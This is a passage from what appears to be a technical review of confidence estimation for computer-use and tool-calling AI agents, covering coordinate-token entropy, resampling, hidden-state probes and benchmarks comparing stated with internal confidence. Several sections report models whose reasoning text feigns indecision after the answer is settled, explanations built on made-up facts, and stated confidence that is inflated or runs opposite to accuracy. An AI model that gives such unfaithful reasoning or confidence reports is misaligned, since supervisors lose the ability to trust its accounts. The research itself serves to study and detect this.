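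In the correct click, the model spread its probability almost evenly across the ten units digits, but any of them would have hit the target. In the wrong click, it split its probability among five positions 100 units apart. The plain average makes the correct click look less certain than the wrong one, and the weighted average reverses that order.

The paper's main test used three open agents of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ScreenSpot-Pro and on ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 tasks from consumer apps and websites. It compared PACE with twelve other scores. Some ask the model to assess itself, some use the whole response, some use ten sampled clicks and the rest use the coordinate tokens in other ways. PACE had the highest AUROC for all three agents on both tests. The ScreenSpot-Pro results include these:

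| AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the whole response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Entropy of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Plain coordinate entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

For EvoCUA-8B, most of the improvement over whole-response entropy comes from looking only at the coordinates. The place weights add just 0.010, which could be due to chance. Across eight agents, the weights added an average of 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.066 on ScreenSpot-v2. The practical benefit can be larger than these differences suggest. If EvoCUA-8B withheld the 30% of its ScreenSpot-v2 clicks with the lowest scores, it would stop 72.2% of its wrong clicks using PACE and 59.5% using plain coordinate entropy. But PACE performed poorly for MAI-UI-8B on ScreenSpot-v2, with an AUROC of only 0.596,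 although the agent made so few errors there that the estimate is imprecise.

The exact digit weights make little difference, since using the hundreds digit alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.847 across the three agents on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 0.851 for PACE. The lower digits become useful when the click lands close to the target. For errors of less than 50 pixels, plain coordinate entropy beat PACE for two of the three agents, including EvoCUA-8B (0.832 to 0.789).

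PACE also has a weakness near multiples of 100. If the model is split evenly between 499 and 500, the hundreds digit carries a full bit of entropy, although the two clicks are one unit apart. A control 30 units wide straddles a multiple of 100 about 30% of the time. Entropy also does not depend on how far apart the competing digits are, so a split between 1 and 9 counts the same as one between 5 and 6.

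Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, proposed a score that uses the numerical order of the digits. They observed that 5 and 7 also tend to get high scores when a model correctly chooses 6, and that this smooth pattern often breaks down when the model has confused one icon with another. PACE beat a baseline named after their score, but that baseline uses only the gap between the two most likely digits, so the comparison does little to test the original idea.

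The place weights make sense only if a digit in a given place always represents the same distance. The weights made the ranking slightly worse for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel positions on screens of varying resolution. Some models merge several digits into one token, so they have no separate hundreds digit to weight. PACE is also a ranking score, so it needs a separate calibration step to convert it into a probability that the click is right.

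### After the reasoning has settled

When an agent reasons before it acts, the probability of its click depends on what it has just written. Suppose that over ten runs on the biologist's toolbar, the reasoning settles on the overlapping squares five times, on the File menu three times and on a gear icon twice. In one of the first five runs the agent writes "I'll click the overlapping squares", and the model then puts 97% of its probability on positions inside that icon. The 97% is correct as a prediction of where the click will land after that sentence. Before the reasoning began, the chance of a click there was about 50%. The two are related by

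P(click | screen) = Σ P(reasoning | screen) × P(click | reasoning, screen),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might have written. A score computed from the action tokens covers only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the agent happened to produce.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares the same models with and without written reasoning as they answer questions about images. It measures how well the probabilities of the answer tokens rank right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the score for ranking answers by mean token entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.171. A version of the model trained specially for reasoning reached 80.3% accuracy, but its ranking score was −0.056, no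 better than chance. Token probabilities had gone up for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Their explanation is that the answer appears in the reasoning before the model formally states it. To test this, they took 3,900 responses to another set of questions, blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score for sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The result was less clear on MathVista, where random blanks did a lot of damage, perhaps because they broke up the calculations.

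The effect may be weaker for clicks. An agent's reasoning usually names a control without giving its coordinates, so the model still has to locate it, and doubt about the location can show in the probabilities of the coordinate digits. Those probabilities reflect little doubt about whether it is the right control, because the reasoning has mostly settled that already.

*DualSpec* (2026) reports a similar rise in agents that do research on the web. The log-probabilities of their actions go up when they reason first, and more so for writing a search query than for choosing a page to visit. The paper interprets the rise as a real reduction in uncertainty. That may be right for many searches, since reasoning can settle what to look for. But in the image experiments, probabilities also rose when the reasoning reached a false conclusion, so a rise alone can't distinguish the two cases.

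Measuring an action's probability partway through the reasoning may not help much. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning of several language models. In most cases, a single sentence took the model from having no clear guess to its final answer, and the probability was usually near 0 or near 1. The switch came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in one Gemma model and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. If computer-use agents behave the same way, the probabilities may reflect how close a choice between two icons was only during a short stretch of the reasoning.

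### Uncertainty in the reasoning and in the action

Since the action's probability leaves out doubts that the reasoning has already resolved, an obvious alternative is to score the reasoning itself. Piatrashyn and colleagues compared the two in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and picks text commands. There are no screenshots or coordinates. The agent, Qwen3-80B, reasoned in one call to the model and chose a command in a second call that included the reasoning. Over 100 episodes it took 2,411 steps, of which GPT-5.2, acting as judge, marked 1,555 as right and 856 as wrong. The AUROC of each score was:

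| | Over the action | Over the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean token entropy** | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| **Perplexity** | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| **Sequence probability** | 0.704 | 0.682 |

All three scores gave a better signal when computed over the action than over the reasoning. Many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same command, and the entropy of the reasoning text includes that variation. Sequence probability did nearly as well over the reasoning as over the action. This may be because it falls with every extra token and so partly measures length, and agents may write more when a step is hard.

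These results show that the probabilities of the action tokens still carry some useful information about uncertainty after the agent has reasoned, at least when it chooses from a list of commands. They don't contradict the timing effect, because the experiment had no condition without reasoning. The judge's instructions described wrong steps as repetition, wandering or handling irrelevant objects, so the scores partly detected when an agent was stuck.

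Piatrashyn and colleagues then used the action scores to decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one. When perplexity determined which steps went to GPT-5.2, Qwen3-80B's success rate rose from 68.3% to 80.8%, about the level of GPT-5.2 on its own (78.3%). Handing over a similar number of steps at random gave 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the larger model for some steps, regardless of which ones.

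### Resampling the click or the reasoning

Repeated sampling has the same problem with timing. If researchers keep the agent's sentence "I'll click the overlapping squares" and sample ten clicks after it, nearly all will land on that icon. If they start again from the screenshot and let the agent redo its reasoning each time, five clicks go to the squares, three to the File menu and two to the gear.

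*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) resamples only the click. It samples ten clicks from a grounding model, groups them into regions of the screen and measures how widely they spread. This can reveal uncertainty about which of two identical exit buttons to click, but because the instruction stays the same, it can't reveal whether there was uncertainty about leaving the program when the instruction was written. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which presents a method for training GUI agents, samples the agent's whole response and measures the chance that two responses lead to different actions. For the split of five, three and two, that chance is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62, but it would be close to 0 if the reasoning were held fixed.

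Agents change their plans between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task of OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop work. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. Part of the variation came from the agent's choice of strategy, which resampling a click under a fixed plan would miss. When they gave the GPT-5 agent a plan drawn from its earlier runs and refined it once, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. The same treatment did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share went from 67.3% to 66.2%.

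In image question answering, agreement among fully resampled answers mostly remained reliable where token probabilities failed. Welch and colleagues found that the ranking score for agreement on MathVista rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with it, but fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on a pet-breed naming task.

The right kind of sampling depends on what the agent's words are about. If the agent writes "I'm not sure whether to use this icon or the File menu" and then clicks the icon, the hedge is about a choice made in the reasoning. Comparing the hedge with the 97% probability of the click would make the agent look needlessly cautious. Sampling from before the reasoning shows that the choice was close to even, as the agent said.

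### A confident click on an unknown control

Even full resampling measures only the agent's confidence in where to click. An agent may click the same icon in every run because it is the only promising one, yet still be unsure what the icon does. The coordinate digits don't reflect that doubt, because they are the same whatever the agent thinks the icon does.

The published AUROC figures measure only how well a score predicts hitting the intended control, so they don't show whether it also reflects doubt about what the control does. If the instruction is "export the image" and two distant icons both look plausible, the probability could be split between two values of the click coordinate's hundreds digit because the agent doesn't know which icon exports, or equally because it has trouble finding an icon it knows well. Tao and colleagues found that two small GUI models were worse at locating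 rarely seen icons even when the meaning of each icon was plain, and that many of the models' errors were near misses.

Low confidence in a click position can also be harmless. An agent that knows the program well might be equally likely to export through the toolbar or the File menu, so its clicks would be split between the two even though both work.

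## Confidence read from hidden states

An agent's hidden states, the vectors computed inside its network, might show doubt about what a control does, which the coordinates of a click can't. Researchers can train a probe to read confidence from these states. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the agent and doesn't depend on what the agent writes about its doubts. The method requires open weights and, usually, a record of how earlier actions turned out.

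### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want a probe for the biologist's agent. They have the agent make 1,000 clicks in various programs, save the hidden state h at the last token of each click, and label each click right or wrong. Then they fit a logistic regression,

P(right) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the labels. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along that direction, the higher the probe's confidence.

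A hidden state in a 14-billion-parameter model may have 5,120 numbers, so a probe trained on 1,000 labelled actions would have more weights than examples. It could reproduce every label even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore compress the vectors, penalise large weights and test the probe on actions it wasn't trained on.

The test result depends on which data researchers leave out of training. If they leave out random clicks, the test may include a second click on a toolbar that also appeared in training. Leaving out whole tasks is stricter. For a biologist whose microscopy program is new to the agent, the relevant test leaves out whole programs.

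### Correctness, disagreement and familiarity

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 short statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements to train and test a correctness probe called SAPLMA. They fed each statement to a language model and recorded the hidden states, then trained the probe on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b.

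When OPT-6.7b was given a few labelled examples and asked directly which statements were true, its accuracy was only 54%. A classifier of the same design as SAPLMA that used BERT's hidden states also reached 54%, which suggests that SAPLMA was not simply reacting to the wording. SAPLMA's accuracy for OPT-6.7b was 71% with the 20th of the model's 32 layers and 64% with the last, which mainly serves to produce the next token.

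A probe can also learn how much a model's answers would vary, without anyone checking whether they are right. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the semantic entropy

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If four explanations of the overlapping squares say "export", three say "duplicate" and three say "merge", H is 1.09 using natural logarithms. If all ten agree, H is 0. The researchers labelled each question as high or low in entropy and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from a single hidden state. The trained probe no longer needs the ten samples, and it works even on the hidden state just before the answer begins.

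Across models and question sets, the probe picked out high-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. It also predicted wrong answers. On familiar question sets it did about as well as a correctness probe, and on new ones its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either probe.

In another test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it was trained only on questions without passages.

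Other methods measure how far a hidden state lies from familiar ones. Researchers collect hidden states from familiar data, compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and score a new state with the Mahalanobis distance, which *LM-Polygraph* (2023) gives in squared form as

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The covariance adjusts for how much familiar states vary. If they typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and, independently, by 5 units in another, a deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the score in the first direction and 1 in the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) uses a relative version that subtracts the distance to a broad background dataset, so that states far from both the familiar states and the background do not dominate the scores.

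This distance can be computed without a record of right and wrong actions, but it gives little information about a particular action. In a new microscopy program, it might be large even for a button plainly labelled "Save". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including distances of this kind, on three older open models. The scores were often only weakly linked to unsupported answers, and the link varied with the task and the model.

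Suppose the icon with overlapping squares merges channels, but the agent says "export" all ten times. A semantic entropy probe should give low uncertainty, because it is trained to predict disagreement between answers and these answers all agree. A correctness probe could flag the click if its training data included similar mistakes by the agent. The Mahalanobis distance would depend on how unusual the model's hidden states are when it processes the program, regardless of what the icon does.

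### Coding agents over whole tasks

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested whether hidden states predict success when an agent works through several steps. The agents ran on three open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion. They attempted 200 tasks in the Bash command line, 1,014 database queries in SQL and 971 programming tasks in Python. An agent had up to ten turns per task, and in each turn it wrote a thought and an action and then saw the result. An automatic check determined whether it had completed the task.

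The action probe takes the final-layer hidden state at the end of each action, except the command that submits the answer. It averages these states over the attempt, compresses the average to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression.

Their other method, the trajectory measure, describes how the hidden state moves as the agent goes from observation to reasoning, action and feedback. It uses 28 features, including the angle between successive states and path efficiency, which is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the total distance travelled. Path efficiency is low when the hidden state keeps returning to where it was. A logistic regression converts the features into an estimated chance of success.

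The researchers compared both methods with two based on token probabilities. One averages the probabilities over all the agent's thoughts and actions and converts the average into a chance of success. The other, holistic trajectory calibration (HTC), uses 48 features of how the probabilities change during the attempt. These are the AUROC values on held-out tasks:

| | Average token probability | HTC | Trajectory measure | Action probe |
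|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 14B, Bash** | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| **Qwen 14B, SQL** | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| **Qwen 14B, Python** | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| **Qwen 7B, Bash** | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| **Qwen 7B, SQL** | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| **Qwen 7B, Python** | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| **DeepSeek, Bash** | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
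| **DeepSeek, SQL** | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| **DeepSeek, Python** | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe was best in eight of the nine settings. On DeepSeek's Bash tasks, it scored below both HTC and the trajectory measure. With only about 45 successes in about 200 tasks, each of those AUROC values has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the order could be due to chance. The trajectory measure beat HTC in only five settings, so methods that use hidden states don't always outperform those that use how token probabilities change over the attempt.

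In five settings, the average token probability had a lower calibration error than the action probe, but a low calibration error does not show that a measure can distinguish successful tasks from failed ones. On DeepSeek's Bash tasks, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.482, about the same as assigning every task the overall success rate of 22.5%.

The comparison doesn't include a baseline for stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the probe works better than asking the agent how confident it is. It also doesn't test agents on a graphical interface. The token-probability baseline was probably at a disadvantage because it averaged over thoughts as well as actions, and predictable text dilutes the average.

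The AUROC values also come from completed attempts. The action probe's average includes actions the agent took after seeing error messages, so the probe may succeed partly by detecting attempts that had already gone wrong. Mammen and colleagues propose using the probe to stop an agent before it acts, but that use would need to be tested on the hidden states available at that point.

Kumar and colleagues computed hidden-state scores for single clicks on graphical interfaces. A search found no study that tested a probe on whole tasks on these interfaces.

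### Tool calls

Studies of tool calls come closer to judging a single action before it happens. A tool call consists of a function name and arguments, such as a weather forecast function with the arguments "Sydney" and "five days", and an agent can get either the function or the arguments wrong.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tracked how a tool call forms by converting each layer's hidden states into text as if that layer were the last. The early layers of Llama-3-8B produced gibberish, while the text from later layers increasingly resembled the final call. They suspected that a call is less trustworthy if it changes drastically in the last few layers. Their method, MICE, measures how similar each layer's text is to the final call and gives these similarities, along with the call's token probability, to a trained classifier.

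They judged MICE by how useful its decisions would be. A correct call earns 1 point, making no call earns 0, and a wrong call costs c points. If the chance that the call is right is p, making it is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong call costs 1 point, the agent should act above 50% confidence, and if it costs 9, only above 90%. Merging the biologist's channels and saving the file would belong at the costly end. For Llama-3-8B, the average points per request were:

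| Cost of a wrong call | 1/9 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token probability as it stands** | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| **Token probability, recalibrated** | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| **MICE** | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

When wrong calls carry the highest penalty, most of the improvement comes from recalibrating the token probability, which prevents the losses. MICE adds another 0.024 points per request, equivalent to 2.4 correct calls per 100 requests. Token probability was also MICE's most important feature, about three times as important as the next in the version shown here. MICE lost its advantage over recalibrated token probabilities when Subramani and colleagues tested it on tools missing from its training data, a situation similar to that of an agent in an unfamiliar program.

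Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a correctness probe on calls to tools such as loan and carbon-footprint calculators. The probe uses the last layer's hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. For GPT-OSS-20B, it caught 53% of the wrong calls, and 86% of the calls it flagged were wrong. Running the agent three times and checking whether the calls agreed caught 79% of the wrong calls with no false alarms, but took several times as much compute. For Qwen-7B, the probe classified 74% of the calls correctly, while accepting every call would have been right 83% of the time.

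Even these figures may be too favourable. Healy and colleagues say they set aside a fifth of their 2,411 calls for testing, but the detailed results for two of the three models cover all 2,411, which would include the training examples.

### Settled answers behind undecided reasoning

Probes can also predict which answer a model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Comparing these predictions with the reasoning text shows whether the answer is already predictable while the text still expresses uncertainty.

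In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict each model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states up to any point in the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning text up to the same point and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the final answer well before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA questions, R1's probe and Gemini improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the reasoning was helping to produce the answer. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference between the two question sets.

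In one example, R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" a historical term and went through all four options three times, but the probe assigned one option a probability above 90% throughout.

The study also checked whether "wait"-style reconsiderations accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses had 0.015 reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.033 in the rest. According to the abstract, reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but these rates differ only by a factor of about two. Reconsiderations also didn't reliably come before or after the shifts. A "wait" is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but it doesn't show when the uncertainty arose.

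For agents, a choice may be predictable even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether each would call a tool. On two benchmarks, the AUROC was above 0.90 before the model had written any reasoning. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. But the prompt often makes the right choice clear, for instance when none of the available tools fits the request, so an early probe could be detecting that rather than a decision by the model.

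*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, includes a check for this problem. A classifier that saw only the text predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.631. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than the classifier within statistical error. At the end of the reasoning, their AUROC jumped to 0.976. In this case, the model seems to have decided late, rather than having already settled on a choice while its reasoning still looked undecided. The paper also warns that a probe applied after the reasoning may pick up information copied from the text the model just wrote. Agreement between such a probe and the agent's stated reasons does not show that the agent had those reasons before writing them.

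An agent can decide early to click an icon without knowing what the icon does, so its later hedges may still be sincere. Checking such a hedge would require a probe trained on the agent's varying explanations of the icon.

### Does the agent know?

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model might "know" that a statement it has just generated is false, and that their probe extracts the model's "internal belief". But a successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain information related to the agent's success. They could contain it for several reasons even if the agent has no usable sense that it is about to fail.

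The probe may be detecting task difficulty. Kossen and colleagues got very high probe scores on one set of biomedical questions. They attributed this to its many yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for disagreement, so a probe could score well by doing little more than recognising them. They also suggest that correctness probes may learn which subjects a model is weak in.

Mammen and colleagues can't rule out something similar, because each agent attempted each task only once. Their probe might give low scores to complicated database queries regardless of how the attempt went. Having the agent attempt each task many times would show whether the probe separates successes from failures on the same task. For clicks, researchers should also compare the probe with a classifier trained on only the instruction and screenshot, to see whether the agent's hidden states improve the predictions.

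A correctness probe is trained on outcomes the agent never saw, so it may detect signs of failure even when the agent is confident. This is less of a problem for semantic entropy probes, which are trained to predict the variation in the model's own answers. But the agent doesn't have access to those probes either, and it may not use the information they pick up.

Probes may also fail on unfamiliar material, where the biologist would need them most. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on true and false statements altered with typos, negation, odd word order or translation. On simple, unaltered statements, probes of Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. For every model and probing method, separation worsened as the statements became less like ordinary text. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements,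 so the problem seems to lie in the hidden states and not just in probes that learned the wrong cue.

Researchers disagree about how general these signals are. Haller and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark, who argue that models represent truth consistently across tasks. They also cite work in which probes carried over to tasks requiring similar skills, and evidence that SAPLMA fails on negated versions of its own training statements. None of this work used screenshots, so it is unknown how well a probe would carry over from Photoshop to a microscopy program.

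A causal test can show whether the model actually uses the information. Researchers change the hidden state along the direction the probe found and see whether the behaviour changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state before "no call" decisions from the average before "call" decisions to get a direction v, then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

h′ = h + αv.

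At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the researchers pushed towards a call or away from one. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. So the direction affects the decision and isn't just correlated with it. But the changes were very large, at 12 or 30 times the average difference between the two kinds of decision. A change of 4 times that difference reversed only 10% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one of the benchmarks.

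The reasoning text often adapted to the altered decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. When pushed towards a tool call, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly changed models' answers by altering their hidden states, and found that some of the explanations relied on made-up facts.

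Pushing Qwen3-4B away from a tool call could also make it hedge. Two judge models compared 100 such responses with the originals and gave the same classification to 73. They classified 37 of those 73 as containing substantially more hedging or re-evaluation, though the user's request and the tools were unchanged. In 19 of those 37, the model still made the call.

That experiment changed the agent's choice to act, not its confidence. To test confidence, researchers would take the direction that predicts wrong clicks and add it to the hidden states at steps where the agent normally clicks at once. If the agent then hovers over the icon or asks the biologist more often, and adding a random direction of the same length does not have this effect, the agent's behaviour depends on the signal the probe reads. They would also subtract the direction at steps where the agent normally checks first, to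 see whether it clicks without checking. Results from small changes would be more convincing, because large changes can push the network into states it never reaches on its own.

Even a positive result would leave some doubt about what the signal represents. The agent might become more careful because its altered state resembles those produced by difficult screens in general, not because it represents doubt about this icon. Researchers could check by putting a plainly labelled button next to the ambiguous icon and asking the agent to operate each in turn. If the change makes the agent equally cautious about both, the signal probably represents general difficulty.

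## Stated and internal confidence compared on the same clicks

Argus, a benchmark published by Kumar and colleagues in June 2026, scores stated and internal confidence on the same clicks. On four open-weight models, internal scores separated correct clicks from incorrect ones much better than stated confidence did. On three closed models, stated confidence ranked first in half of the tests. However, the researchers had no access to those models' internals, and the strongest result may come from malformed responses.

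### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark uses four sets of single-click tasks: ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and two sets from desktop software, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. Two of the four open models, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, are general-purpose models that accept images. The other two, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B, specialise in graphical interfaces.

For each task, the model produces one click at the lowest randomness setting, and every score applies to that click. The researchers also sample five more clicks, reword the instruction three times and alter the screenshot three times, for example by adding noise. Of the 27 scores, five use token probabilities and five use hidden states. Nine use the sampled clicks, and some of these nine also use token probabilities. Three use attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier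 token, and two use the reworded instructions or altered screenshots. The remaining three use the model's self-assessment.

Probes and some other scores need labelled examples, so the researchers fit these on 20% of the tasks and test on the other 80%. They repeat this with 50 random splits and average the results.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A one-stage prompt asks for the click and a confidence number in the same response. A two-stage prompt asks for the click first and the number in a second turn. Kumar and colleagues used both but don't print the wording. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) print a second-turn prompt in *HyperClick* that asks for "only a float number ranging from 0 to 1" as the model's confidence in its answer. They used a second turn for the UI-TARS models because these models followed instructions relatively poorly after heavy training on interface data.

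Neither version is clearly better. On the closed models in Argus, the two-stage number had the higher AUROC in 7 of 12 tests.

The third form of self-assessment, P(True), mixes stated and internal confidence by asking the model for a judgement but measuring a token probability. The researchers show the model its own click, ask whether it is right, and record the probability that the model gives to the word "True". If P(True) were 0.55 for one icon and 0.98 for another, the model would probably write "True" both times, so a supervisor who read only its answers would miss the difference. P(True) also differs from the probability of the click itself, because it is the probability of an answer to a separate question.

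Stated and internal confidence can differ widely on the same clicks. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* compared them on ScreenSpot-Pro, using a version of P(True) in which the model chooses between options A and B. EvoCUA-8B's two clicks in Stata, one right and one wrong, had very different coordinate probabilities, but P(True) was 0.98 for both. For MAI-UI-8B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.760, about the same as plain coordinate entropy (0.759). But when MAI-UI-8B rated its confidence from 1 to 10, the AUROC was 0.423, so its wrong clicks tended to get higher ratings than its right ones. The model's probabilities contained information about its errors that its written ratings did not convey. The ratings of the two other agents in the comparison also did worse than guessing.

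### Open models

The table gives the AUROC of the best hidden-state score in Argus, followed by that of the best self-assessment, including P(True).

| | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 0.817 / 0.668 | 0.883 / 0.682 | 0.786 / 0.719 | 0.815 / 0.704 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-72B** | 0.764 / 0.633 | 0.889 / 0.654 | 0.838 / 0.674 | 0.834 / 0.671 |
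| **UI-TARS-1.5-7B** | 0.762 / 0.601 | 0.877 / 0.582 | 0.863 / 0.635 | 0.818 / 0.598 |
| **POINTS-GUI-G-8B** | 0.843 / 0.535 | 0.881 / 0.620 | 0.820 / 0.580 | 0.796 / 0.517 |

The best hidden-state score beats the best self-assessment in all 16 combinations, by an average of 0.20. This comparison favours the hidden states because their best scores are trained on labelled tasks from the same dataset, while the self-assessments use no labels. Token probabilities make a fairer comparison, since they need no labels either. The best token-probability score also beats the best self-assessment in all 16 combinations, by an average of 0.12, so labels may explain part of the hidden-state lead but not all of it.

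Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, a hidden-state score, performed poorly, with AUROCs between 0.386 and 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. The relative version reached 0.681 to 0.863. Forms of self-assessment also differed. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's one-stage stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.654, but its P(True) had only 0.384, so reversing the P(True) ranking would have worked better.

Training a model to click seems to damage P(True) in particular. Kumar and colleagues treat UI-TARS-1.5-7B as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on interfaces. On OSWorld-G, P(True) fell from 0.719 in Qwen to 0.509 in UI-TARS, about the level of guessing, while the best hidden-state score rose from 0.786 to 0.863. The hidden states still contained information about which clicks would fail, or at least about which tasks were hard, but the model's judgement of its own clicks no longer reflected it. The written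 numbers didn't worsen in the same way, and the two-stage number improved on all four datasets, though from a very low starting point.

The results don't depend much on the rule for counting a click as correct. Accepting clicks up to 10 pixels outside the target didn't change which score was best in any of the 16 combinations. When the researchers ranked the wrong clicks by how far they missed, the best score was usually a different one, but never a self-assessment.

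Even a confidence score that ranks clicks well leaves a lot of uncertainty about where the target is. For UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro, a circle around the click needed a radius of 1,469 pixels to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. Letting the radius vary with the confidence score reduced the average radius to 1,076 pixels, but a circle of that size still covers a large part of a high-resolution screen.

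### How inflated the numbers are

AUROC can't show whether a model's stated confidence is too high. Zhang and colleagues checked for such overconfidence on ScreenSpot-Pro in October 2025, before training their own model to state better confidence. Their chart shows that average token-probability confidence and average stated confidence both exceed accuracy across several general and specialist models.

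They also report what they call average precision at various cutoffs of stated confidence, but this appears to be the percentage of clicks at or above each cutoff that were correct.

| | Accuracy, all clicks | Stated 0.5 or more | Stated 0.75 or more | Stated 0.9 or more | Stated 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| **Doubao** | 13.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
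| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 22.5 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| **Kimi-VL** | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 40.6 |
| **MiMo-VL-7B** | 38.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| **UI-TARS-7B** | 37.6 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| **UI-TARS-1.5-7B** | 37.2 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.4 |

With good calibration, every value in the last column would be at least 95, but the highest is 40.6. The stated confidences also give little help in choosing which clicks to trust. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about a quarter of the time whether the cutoff was 0.5 or 0.95. It may have given nearly every click a confidence above 0.95, or its confidence may have varied without any relation to accuracy. The table doesn't show how many clicks passed each cutoff, so we can't tell which. MiMo-VL was less accurate above the cutoffs than overall, which could mean that higher confidence went with lower accuracy or that the researchers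 handled responses without a stated confidence differently.

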